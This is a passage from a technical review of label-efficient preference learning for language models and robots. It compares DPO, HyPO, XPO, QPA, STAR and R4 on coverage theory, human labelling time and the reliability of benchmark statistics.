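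Pre-trained knowledge is likely to help least where people disagree. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that small models did no better than chance on subjective datasets when prompted to label responses themselves. It also points out that labels from a language model reflect that model's preferences instead of those of the people it should serve. A model may be able to predict which of two explanations most readers would find clearer, but it can't predict which tone a particular group of users prefers without feedback from some of them.

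## What does theory say about labelling the policy's own outputs?

Self-labels can't fully replace human feedback, so it matters which responses people label. A fixed dataset contains responses from whatever model existed when someone collected it, but people can also label new responses as the policy changes. QPA's error bound implied that these fresh labels make the learner's estimates of the current policy's value more accurate. Work on language models addresses the harder question of whether they also help the learner find a better policy.

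### The coverage ratio

Most of the answers depend on coverage. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the labelled responses and $\pi^*$ the policy that the learner wants to reach. The coverage ratio is

$$C=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

It equals 1 if the two policies are identical, and it is large if the target policy often gives a response that the data rarely contain.

Suppose the target gives the best response 90% of the time and the initial model gives it 1% of the time, so the ratio is 90. A labelled pair contains two independent samples from the initial model, so it includes the best response with probability $1-0.99^2$, or about 20 times in 1,000 pairs. Once training raises the model's probability of giving that response to 10%, the ratio is 9 and about 190 of the next 1,000 pairs include it.

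A pair that shows the best response twice reveals nothing about how it compares with others, however. The table separates the two counts.

| Probability of the best response | Pairs per 1,000 that contain it | Pairs per 1,000 that compare it with another response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 190 | 180 |
| 50% | 750 | 500 |
| 90% | 990 | 180 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 20 |

Labelling pairs of responses from a nearly converged policy therefore wastes most of the labels, because the responses are usually too alike to compare, like segments from a robot with a settled gait. If one response came from the policy at 99% and the other from the initial model at 1%, about 980 of 1,000 pairs would be useful comparisons.

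### Fixed labels with unlabelled samples

Samples from the policy can help even when nobody labels them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using the same fixed human labels. DPO uses only the labelled pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning also samples new responses from the policy and measures the learned reward and the KL penalty on them.

The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded true rewards, and a learned reward (the implicit reward, for DPO) with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses. DPO and reinforcement learning then both fall short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For DPO, $C$ must bound the ratio for every possible policy, while for reinforcement learning it only has to do so for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference,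 as long as the reward model's scores are also bounded.

DPO's condition is almost impossible to meet with free text. One possible policy always gives the response that is least likely under the reference, so $C$ is at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that is about $10^{470}$. The condition for reinforcement learning is weaker, but Song and colleagues note that even a limited KL divergence allows exponentially large ratios.

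A small example shows how DPO can fail. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives a third response, D. A and B both have a reward of zero, and $\beta=0.1$. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both, each gets a probability of $0.5e^{-0.1}$, or 0.452. The remaining 9.5% goes to D, which was never in a comparison. The KL penalty for giving a response that the reference never gives is infinite, so the policy's objective falls to minus infinity. Real language models give every response some probability, which keeps the penalty finite, but the labels still don't determine where the leftover probability goes.

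Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own unlabelled responses. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts, using a dataset of human comparisons and Pythia models of two sizes. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
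| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO achieved its gain without further human labels, although it still won less often than full reinforcement learning had in earlier work. On chat, using preference labels from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, HyPO raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 26.0% to 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

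### Fixed labels against fresh ones

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind SPA) studies what new labels add. In the version of DPO it analyses, each round samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, labels them, and trains the next policy on them. The initial model remains the reference throughout.

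Their main theorem concerns a simple class of policies,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model, $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of a response, and $\theta$ holds their weights. The target's weights lie within a distance $R$ of the initial model's. The theorem assumes that the class contains the target policy, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the features vary in every direction under the target. Coverage here compares how much the features vary under two policies, which can give a much smaller number than the maximum ratio. It must also worsen fairly smoothly with distance from the target.

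If the current policy's weights are at a distance $r_k$ from the target's, a batch of $n$ labels reduces the distance to $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2\propto\frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

The new policy is closer to the target, so it has better coverage, and the next batch of the same size reduces the error further. If the first batch is large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

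Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ with a fixed dataset from the initial model takes at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. Fresh labelling takes about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C$ labels, whichever is larger. If $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fixed dataset needs about 100,000 labels, while fresh labelling needs about four rounds of 2,500, or 10,000 in total.

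These figures leave out constants, which are very large. With the regularisation setting that the paper recommends and only ten features, the proof multiplies the required batch size by at least 280,000. The theorem therefore describes how the number of labels needed grows, but nobody could use it to decide how many to collect. The advantage of fresh labels is also limited. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both methods need a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the saving approaches a factor of about $C/R^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

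Under a stronger assumption about coverage, the theory implies that it's better to collect more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the learner needs precision, than in the middle. Lee and colleagues found no large gain on most robot tasks from asking more queries early or late, but they didn't test this schedule.

### Do the experiments show fewer labels?

Kim and colleagues tested fresh labels on the summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and GPT-5 mini judged the summaries. Over five runs, DPO with fresh labels kept improving through five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off early and got worse after its first pass through that data.

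The comparison gave both methods five passes of training, but the method with fresh labels received five batches of labels and the other received only one. It shows that new labels help more than reusing old ones, which is a much weaker claim than that collecting fresh labels reduces the total number needed. A stronger test would give the fixed dataset five times as many pairs from the initial model.

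The chat experiment has a similar limitation. It used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with labels from a reward model called ArmoRM.

| Training | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0% |
| Fixed data, three passes | 41.3% |
| Fresh labels, round 1 | 39.8% |
| Fresh labels, round 2 | 43.2% |
| Fresh labels, round 3 | 45.4% |

After one round, the learner with fresh labels had no advantage, because it had trained only on responses from the starting model. It moved ahead of the learner with fixed data in the second round, after receiving a second batch of labels.

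Fresh sampling can also over-optimise the reward if each round uses the previous policy as its reference and fits the same reward again. Like the idealised self-labelling learner, such a policy optimises the reward more strongly each round, until almost all its probability falls on the highest-scoring responses. Kim and colleagues tested this with a method called REBEL, which is unrelated to Chakraborty and colleagues' method of the same name. Its length-corrected win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. When they subtracted part of the reward that the policy had already absorbed, the rate rose to 44.1% by the fifth. The difference is small, but the decline came where their theory predicted it.

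### When the policy never gives the best response

Coverage can only improve in this way if the first batch contains some information about good responses. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of generating the best response, that response has only a 0.2% chance of appearing in 1,000 pairs. If it doesn't appear, no label will favour it, so the next policy is unlikely to generate it either.

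Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can trap online DPO even when there are only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, some initial model exists for which the policy may stay at least 1/8 below the best objective throughout the first

$$T=\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

labels. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta=0.05$ the formula gives only six labels, but at $\beta=0.01$ it gives about 134,000. Small values of $\beta$ let the policy move far from the initial model, which is exactly when it most needs to find responses that the model rarely gives.

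Their method, XPO, adds one term to DPO's loss. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference model. The learner minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)-\sum_i\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell_i^+-\ell_i^-)}},$$

where $\ell_i^+$ and $\ell_i^-$ are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first lowers the probability of responses that the reference model typically gives, unless the labels support them. Since probabilities must add up to one, other responses become more likely.

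For example, suppose the reference gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and the new term moves the policy to 90% and 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy's implicit reward is now 0.24 higher for B than for A, although nobody has compared them. About 109 of the next 1,000 pairs will contain B, up from 20. If people prefer A, the DPO loss will lower B's probability again.

XPO's term is a form of optimism. In the formula for the implicit reward, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest objective any policy can reach on a prompt, and it equals the reward of $\tilde y$ minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio. Lowering the probability of $\tilde y$ without changing its reward therefore means assuming that something better exists. The term favours alternatives to the reference model's usual responses, unlike REBEL's plus sign, which favoured what the policy already did. Adding a constant to every reward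 for a prompt doesn't change the policy's probabilities, so it can't dominate XPO's term the way it could dominate REBEL's.

XPO's guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the best policy, that log-ratios have a limit, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. With high probability, the number of labels needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective is then proportional to

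$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the worst coverage ratio for any policy in the class when the data come from the best possible sampling distribution, so a poor initial model doesn't increase it. In the case with two responses, a distribution that gives each of them half the time keeps $C_{\text{cov}}$ at 2 or less, however rarely the initial model gives the better one.

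Like PbPO's bound, the bound on the number of labels grows very quickly with the range of rewards. It contains a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 55 at $R_{\max}=1$ and nearly 500 million at $R_{\max}=5$. $C_{\text{cov}}$ can also be very large for free text if the policy class contains many unrelated policies.

The practical evidence is preliminary. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a preference model of the same size to provide the labels. They compared XPO with the same procedure at $\alpha=0$, which is close to ordinary online DPO.

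| Round | DPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | XPO, AlpacaEval 2.0 | DPO, Arena-Hard | XPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 22.1% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 24.7% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.9% | 27.2% |

The AlpacaEval figures include the length correction, and Arena-Hard is another chat benchmark. XPO finished about two points ahead on both, but Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three or four points between training runs. XPO after two rounds didn't match DPO after three on either benchmark, so the table doesn't show that XPO needs fewer labels. Another model, trained on the best and worst of eight responses instead of two random ones, scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval (31.7%) and lower on Arena-Hard (23.1%), but XPO generated only a quarter as many responses.

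### Replacing labels with computation

XPO's extra term makes its objective hard to minimise. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) points out that nobody knows how to do this in polynomial time, even for the simple policies that Kim and colleagues analysed. The paper then distinguishes the number of labels a learner needs from the number of responses it must generate.

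A learner can need few labels even when the initial model has poor coverage, but it may then need more computation. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm in their framework must generate a number of responses at least proportional to the smaller of $C$ and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. If the target policy nearly always gives a response that the initial model gives one time in a million, the learner may have to generate around a million responses, though it doesn't have to ask a person about most of them.

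Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, exploits this by drawing extra samples from the initial model to narrow the search before collecting feedback. For the simple policies, the number of labels grows only polynomially with the number of features, $1/\beta$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The computation also grows polynomially with $C$. They show that methods that explore only by changing the training objective, as XPO does, can't match this combination in polynomial time. The main analysis uses numerical rewards, but the algorithm extends to comparisons.

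Kim and colleagues deal with poor coverage in another way, by taking half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses designed to cover all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed doesn't depend on $C$. But constructing the fixed set means solving an optimisation problem over all responses to each prompt, which is realistic only when each prompt has few possible responses.

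PPE pursued a similar aim for robots by steering exploration towards rare behaviour near the current policy. XPO's theory could in principle apply to robots too, since it covers any task in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This excludes robots whose feet sometimes slip at random.

### Using imperfect reward models to choose responses

An existing reward model may already roughly identify good responses. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to choose which responses people should compare. People still supply the labels, so a bad reward model can waste queries but doesn't directly add false preferences to the data, whereas incorrect pseudo-labels do.

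The method relies on a link between a policy's quality and its coverage. Huang and colleagues average the coverage ratio over the target policy's responses instead of taking the maximum. If the target gives two responses 90% and 10% of the time, this average is 81 when the current policy gives the first response 1% of the time, and about 8 when it gives it 10% of the time. They prove that the average is at most

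$$1+\kappa\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta},$$

where $J_\beta$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, and $\kappa$ grows roughly as $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$. A policy that comes close to the best objective therefore also produces the responses that the best policy favours. Without the KL penalty this would be false. Two policies that always give different but almost equally good responses have nearly the same reward and no coverage of each other at all.

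With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=1$, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best objective has an average ratio of at most 1.9. At $\beta=0.1$, which is more typical of practice, the bound is nearly 50 million even for a policy that falls only 0.01 short. The principle may still be useful there, but the bound is too loose to support it.

The resulting algorithm, TPO, uses an ordinary exploration method such as XPO for some of its queries. For the rest, it estimates the value of several candidate policies and samples from the best. One candidate comes from each existing reward model, and another comes from training on all the human labels so far. Suppose there are $W$ reward models, and the best one leads to a policy whose value is $\Delta$ below optimal. The existing models then help most during roughly the first $W^2/\Delta^2$ labels, which is 1,600 labels for four models and a gap of 0.1, ignoring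 constants. Later, the policy trained on the accumulated labels becomes better than the policies from the existing models, so those models' errors don't limit the learner permanently.

Because these values are hard to estimate, the practical version chooses the candidate that wins most often against the current policy. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on news summarisation with T5-small, a language model of about 80 million parameters. The candidates came from two measures of similarity to expert summaries and from two larger T5 models. A reward model based on Llama 3 took the place of people, so the experiment tests transfer between automatic judges.

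### What the theorems assume about people

All these guarantees treat disagreement as random noise around one reward function, but real disagreement often has a different structure. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. No reward function can represent this cycle, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score. If 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones, the model scores short answers slightly higher, as if everyone had the same slight preference for them.

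Ordinary carelessness also causes errors that more data can't remove. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 4, so people should choose the better one 98% of the time. If they accidentally reverse 10% of their answers, they choose it only 89% of the time, and the estimated gap is about 2. Even with unlimited labels, DPO would change the log-ratio between the two responses by only about half as much as it should. The perfect scripted teacher in most robot experiments violates the assumption in the opposite direction, because it never makes mistakes.

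The theorems also assume that the policy class contains the best policy, or equivalently that some available reward function matches the true one up to a constant for each prompt. Huang and colleagues allow the borrowed reward models to be wrong, but still assume this about the learner's own class. Kim and colleagues note that their results can cover a target outside the class if they add an error term, which doesn't shrink with more labels.

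The results also count every label equally, although some take much more effort. If people can't decide in 60% of cases, as with the closest pairs in DAPPER's study, 1,000 usable labels take about 2,500 queries. Choosing the best and worst of eight responses, as was done to train the model that Xie and colleagues compared with XPO, would take a person at least ten pairwise comparisons but adds only one pair to the training data.

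## What does each method cost in human time, computation and reliability?

The number of labels alone is a poor measure of human time, which also depends on how long each comparison takes, what share of pairs people can't decide on, and how long they wait for the policy to train. These factors can cancel the time saved by collecting fewer labels, or make the saving much larger.

### A formula for human time

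Suppose a learner needs $N$ usable labels and asks for them in $S$ rounds. A person spends $t$ seconds on each pair, can't decide on a fraction $u$ of the pairs, and loses $W$ seconds in each gap between rounds. The human time is then

$$T=\frac{N\,t}{1-u}+(S-1)\,W.$$

$W$ is zero if the person can do other work while the policy trains, and the full training time if they have to wait. The formula assumes that undecided pairs take as long as the others and that the learner gains nothing from them. A learner that trains on ties would waste less of the person's time.

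Few papers report $t$. Christiano and colleagues measured 3 to 5 seconds. Kadokawa and colleagues measured about 7 seconds in their DAPPER study, where the screen showed a reference video as well as the two candidates. Their participants couldn't decide on about 60% of the closest pairs.

People may also need longer clips than the scripted teacher does. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) showed people clips of a hopping robot that lasted up to 200 steps, because 50-step clips were too short to judge. Most of the robot experiments discussed so far used 50 steps, which may be enough for some robots because a step can cover a different amount of time in each simulator.

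### Sixty labels against 150

On the Walker, QPA's return with 60 labels was slightly higher than PEBBLE's with 150 labels chosen by disagreement. If nobody has to wait, QPA costs no more human time as long as

$$60\,t_{\text{QPA}}\le 150\,t_{\text{PEBBLE}},$$

so each of its comparisons can take up to 2.5 times as long. If a PEBBLE comparison takes 7 seconds, a QPA comparison can take 17.5.

Undecidable pairs reduce this margin. The table assumes 7 seconds per pair.

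| Method | Undecidable pairs | Pairs shown | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, 150 labels | 0% | 150 | 17.5 minutes |
| QPA, 60 labels | 0% | 60 | 7 minutes |
| QPA, 60 labels | 30% | 86 | 10 minutes |
| QPA, 60 labels | 60% | 150 | 17.5 minutes |

If people found 60% of QPA's pairs undecidable, the saving would disappear. The rate probably wouldn't be that high throughout training, because early behaviour varies more than a settled gait. People would also find some of PEBBLE's pairs undecidable.

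The break-even factor of 2.5 also depends on which method QPA is compared with. SURF scored 611 with 100 labels and 830 with 150, so linear interpolation suggests it would match QPA's 672 with about 114 labels, which would lower the factor to 1.9. Neither factor is precise, because QPA's lead over PEBBLE in this comparison is only about one standard error.

### Waiting can cost more than answering

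With DAPPER, each round of ten queries takes a person about 70 seconds to answer, and training the policy takes 12 to 13 minutes on one graphics card. Answering 100 queries therefore takes about 12 minutes, plus nearly two hours of waiting if the person has to stay at the screen.

Shorter training between rounds doesn't necessarily reduce the total time. Kadokawa and colleagues tried it with their single-policy baseline, assuming 7 seconds per answer. With the same training per round as DAPPER, the baseline took roughly five times as long to reach the target. Cutting the training to a tenth reduced this to about twice as long as DAPPER. Cutting it to a thirtieth made the total longer again, because the policy needed more rounds and answering now took most of the time. DAPPER was faster in all three cases, even though it trained a new policy from scratch in every round.

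The schedules that Hu and colleagues used show how often a person would have to come back to compare more pairs. The last column again assumes that each answer takes 7 seconds and that the person can decide every pair.

| Task | Labels | Queries per round | Rounds | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 10 | 10 | 12 minutes |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.9 hours |
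| Arm, unlock door | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 3.9 hours |
| Arm, open drawer | 3,000 | 30 | 100 | 5.8 hours |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 19.4 hours |

These schedules suit a scripted teacher, but a person training the Humanoid would have to return 199 times.

With rounds of ten queries and gaps of ten minutes, 60 labels take 57 minutes and 150 labels take 158 minutes. Most of the extra time is spent waiting through 14 gaps instead of 5. PEBBLE could avoid much of this wait by asking more queries per round. QPA is less able to do this, because fewer rounds give the policy more time to move away from the behaviour people last judged. On the Walker, however, QPA stayed ahead of PEBBLE and SURF when Hu and colleagues varied how often the learner asked for labels.

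### The approaches side by side

Auxiliary objectives and pseudo-labels don't choose queries, so a learner always combines them with one of the query rules in the first three columns.

| | Uniform queries | Disagreement queries | Policy-aligned sampling | Auxiliary objectives | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | The standard for comparison | Similar, sometimes fewer | About 40–60% fewer than PEBBLE on some walking tasks | Fewer at small budgets | Fewer at small budgets |
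| Must people stay available during training? | No, if recordings already exist | Yes, if each round depends on earlier answers | Yes, while the policy changes | Depends on the query rule | Depends on the query rule |
| Difficulty of each comparison | Mixed | Mixed | Harder once the behaviour settles | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Extra computation | None | Several reward models | None for choosing queries | Extra gradients or value estimates | More training pairs, and often new responses for language models |
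| Reuse of the human labels | Good if the recordings are varied | Fairly good | Weaker for a policy trained from scratch | Depends on the query rule | Depends on the query rule |
| Main failure | Labels spent on abandoned behaviour | Labels that don't affect the policy's choices | No labels where the policy goes next | Distorted rewards, such as a bonus for existing habits | Repeating the model's own mistakes |

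**Computation.** QPA trains one reward model instead of three, but its cropping can add more computation than this saves. For each labelled pair in a batch, PEBBLE passes one pair of 50-step segments through three networks, while QPA passes 20 pairs of roughly 40-step snippets through one. With equal batches and equally many updates, QPA's reward model therefore processes about five times as many steps as PEBBLE's three combined. This hardly matters for simulated robots, whose networks are small, but it would matter for a large language model, the example Hu and colleagues give to explain why they avoid an ensemble. Using fewer cropped copies of each pair would reduce the computation, and QPA also performed well with ten or none.

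People can label recordings in one sitting, before any policy trains on the result, which removes the waiting term from the formula. Kharyal and colleagues did this with eight participants, who each rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. The researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings for each task and released the ratings for others to reuse. But the clips came from policies that had trained on the true reward. The approach needs varied, partly successful recordings, which may not exist for a new task without a written reward.

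### QPA against Meta-Reward-Net

Policy-aligned sampling changes how queries are chosen, while Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) still chooses them by disagreement and changes the reward model's loss. Hu and colleagues ran QPA, which uses policy-aligned sampling, and MRN with the same labels, taking MRN's additional settings from its paper. QPA did better on most of the walking and standing tasks.

Policy-aligned queries also improved MRN further. This makes sense because recent segments better match the future behaviour that MRN's Q-values describe. But recent queries had already helped PEBBLE, whose reward loss has no Q-value term, so the improvement doesn't prove that the two methods reinforce each other. A full test would run all four combinations of query rule and loss while holding cropping and training batches constant.

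The choice of tasks probably favoured QPA, because the comparison included no robot-arm tasks, where MRN showed its largest gains over PEBBLE in later experiments in *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). On the walking tasks in those experiments, MRN reached 78% of the performance of a learner with the true reward, compared with 70% for PEBBLE. On the arm tasks, MRN reached 61% and PEBBLE 36%. QPA's lead over PEBBLE on the arm tasks was small and uncertain.

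### A rival that leaves the policy out of the reward loss

STAR chooses queries by disagreement and makes two changes to training. It obtains large gains without policy-aligned queries or a policy term in the reward model's loss.

The first is to soften the labels. If a person prefers segment A, the target probability for A is $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The loss for that pair is then smallest when

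$$R_A-R_B=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The best gap between the two totals is 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ordinary loss has no such limit and keeps widening the gap, which makes the model overconfident about the few pairs it has seen. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters sometimes answer at random, which weakens this effect but never reverses it. STAR's loss, however, narrows the gap when it becomes too large.

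Soft labels also introduce error because they give every clear preference the same target gap between scores. If people prefer walking to shuffling, shuffling to falling, and walking to falling, no set of scores can put all three pairs 2.2 apart. Bai and colleagues found that too large an $\varepsilon$ biased the model, and that tasks with more labels worked best with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

STAR also trains a second, conservative Q-function. An ordinary Q-function estimates the value of whatever action the policy would take next, even if the robot has never tried it. The conservative one uses only actions in the replay buffer, and the policy is trained to stay close to the actions it rates highly. This limits overestimation of untried actions, but it can't correct a reward model that overrates something the robot has already done. The published formula adds the penalty for straying to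 an objective that the policy maximises, which would push the policy away from the highly rated actions, so the sign is worth checking in the code when reproducing STAR.

Bai and colleagues compared STAR with PEBBLE, SURF and MRN on six tasks, with five runs each and a perfect scripted teacher. They allowed 100 labels on each of the Cheetah, button-pressing and window-opening tasks, 200 on the Walker task, 1,000 on the quadruped task and 4,000 on the task of sweeping an object into a hole. Scores are fractions of what soft actor-critic achieves when trained on the true reward.

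| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three walking or running tasks | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Three robot-arm tasks | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| All six | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

A score of 1.00 means that STAR did as well as the learner given the true reward, which didn't always succeed either. STAR opened the window in only 65% of attempts. The comparison with MRN is probably fair, since two of MRN's developers also worked on STAR. But part of STAR's lead may come from its policy algorithm, since it builds on TD3 while PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic.

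Bai and colleagues avoid this problem in a second experiment, which removes STAR's changes one at a time.

| Version | Cheetah, return | Open window, success | Sweep into hole, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 492 | 10% | 42% |
| Soft labels only | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Conservative Q-function only | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 714 | 65% | 81% |

Each change helped on every task, and combining them helped most. On the Cheetah task, the learner's value estimates were 7% too high with STAR, 25% too high with MRN and 32% too high with SURF.

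The online comparison didn't include QPA, so it doesn't show whether QPA or STAR saves more labels. STAR scored 714 on the Cheetah, higher than the 653 that Hu and colleagues measured for QPA with the same number of labels, but the two experiments used different implementations. A learner could combine the methods by querying recent behaviour, softening the labels and keeping a conservative Q-function. Softening the labels would add almost no computation.

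### A re-test by another group

Kharyal and colleagues, who didn't develop QPA, tested it against their own method, R4, in which people rate single clips instead of comparing two. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and trains the reward model to make these ranks match the ratings.

The table gives final returns over five runs with simulated feedback.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | R4 |
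|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 246 ± 214 | 367 ± 205 | 627 ± 199 | 737 ± 173 |
| Walker, stand | 154 ± 31 | 293 ± 114 | 215 ± 101 | 594 ± 224 |
| Cheetah, run | 464 ± 187 | 496 ± 106 | 502 ± 113 | 748 ± 61 |
| Quadruped, walk | 107 ± 185 | 142 ± 194 | 59 ± 138 | 501 ± 198 |
| Quadruped, run | 215 ± 234 | 120 ± 178 | 63 ± 120 | 451 ± 86 |
| Humanoid, stand | 30 ± 32 | 5 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 | 537 ± 157 |

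QPA again has a large lead over PEBBLE on the Walker walking task, which is good evidence that the lead is real. Its lead on the Cheetah almost disappears, and on both quadruped tasks it has the lowest average of the four methods. Hu and colleagues had found QPA ahead on all of these tasks.

Having fewer labels might explain the change. All three comparison methods did much worse on the quadruped than in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Kharyal and colleagues list rounds of ten labels for this robot, while Hu and colleagues used rounds of 100. QPA may have struggled here for the same reason as on the Humanoid with 5,000 labels, where all its recent behaviour was poor. If so, policy-aligned sampling works best once the learner has enough labels to start making progress.

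The comparison with R4 depends on how one counts feedback. Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same budget, counting each rating or comparison as one unit. They point out that a comparison requires a person to watch two clips, so the other methods would need twice as much viewing. But each simulated rating also carried more information than a comparison. On the Walker, the program sorted the first 40 clips into 16 classes without error, which can convey up to four bits per clip, while a comparison conveys at most one. People who chose their own scale used about six classes on average for the robot arm, which can convey at most 2.6 bits per clip.

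Less viewing may not save time, because choosing among many classes may take longer than picking the better clip. The human study took about an hour for 159 clips of the robot arm, 115 of the hopping robot, or both. That is 13 to 31 seconds per clip, including instructions, practice and questionnaires. The 7 seconds per comparison in DAPPER's study covers only the answers, so these figures don't show which kind of feedback is faster. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they didn't also try comparisons.

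R4 provides another example of a reward model that ranks behaviour less accurately but leads to a better policy. On the Cheetah, the agreement between R4's reward model and the true reward was 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.88 for PEBBLE's, but R4's policy scored 748 and PEBBLE's 464. Each reward model was tested on behaviour from its own training run, so the agreement scores aren't strictly comparable.

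### How reliable are the benchmark results?

With five runs per method, even large differences are hard to detect. Suppose one method is truly better by 100 points and the standard deviation of returns between runs is 150, which is typical of these tables. A standard test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 35 runs per method.

Some published significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. On the Walker walking task, Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 has a higher final return than QPA, with a p-value of 0.005. The means differ by 109 points and both standard deviations exceed 170, so five independent runs per method would give a p-value of about 0.4. The published value matches a calculation with 50 independent results per method, as if the test had treated ten evaluations of each run as separate runs.

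The paper's tests of learning speed, which use the area under the learning curve, do match five runs. The paper claims that R4 learned significantly faster than all its competitors on three of the six tasks, but its tables support this only for the Humanoid at its significance threshold of 0.0125. R4's averages are still far above those of the three comparison methods on most tasks, so the error makes the result less certain but probably doesn't reverse it.

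The older methods also rank differently from paper to paper. Hu and colleagues found SURF clearly ahead of PEBBLE on the Walker, but that lead doesn't appear in the MRN paper, and SURF is well behind in STAR's averages. On the Cheetah with 100 labels, Hu and colleagues found PEBBLE ahead of SURF, while Kharyal and colleagues found SURF slightly ahead. Differences in label budgets and settings, as well as chance, could all contribute.

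In each of these papers, the new method performs best overall. MRN beats PEBBLE and SURF, QPA beats MRN, STAR beats MRN, and R4 beats QPA. Real progress would produce this pattern, but so would researchers tuning their own method more carefully than its competitors. Results confirmed by another group therefore deserve more weight, and QPA's lead over PEBBLE on the Walker walking task is one of the few such results.

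Human feedback would be a harder test, but researchers often leave it out. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of the field from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than the authors. Their own study did test with such people, and R4 learned better from human ratings than an earlier rating method did. But the study didn't include QPA or any other method that learns from comparisons.

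STAR's advantage shrinks when the labels come from real people. Bai and colleagues tested it on fixed recordings with an existing set of human preferences. It averaged 58.7 on maze tasks, compared with 55.9 for the best competing method, and 91.5 on simulated walking and hopping, compared with 88.7. On robot-arm tasks it averaged 77.0, slightly below the 79.3 of Inverse Preference Learning. Its leads of 3 to 5% on the first two groups of tasks are much smaller than its 35% lead over MRN with a scripted teacher. The human labels may not be the only reason, since learning from fixed recordings also limits how much differences between reward models can affect the policy.
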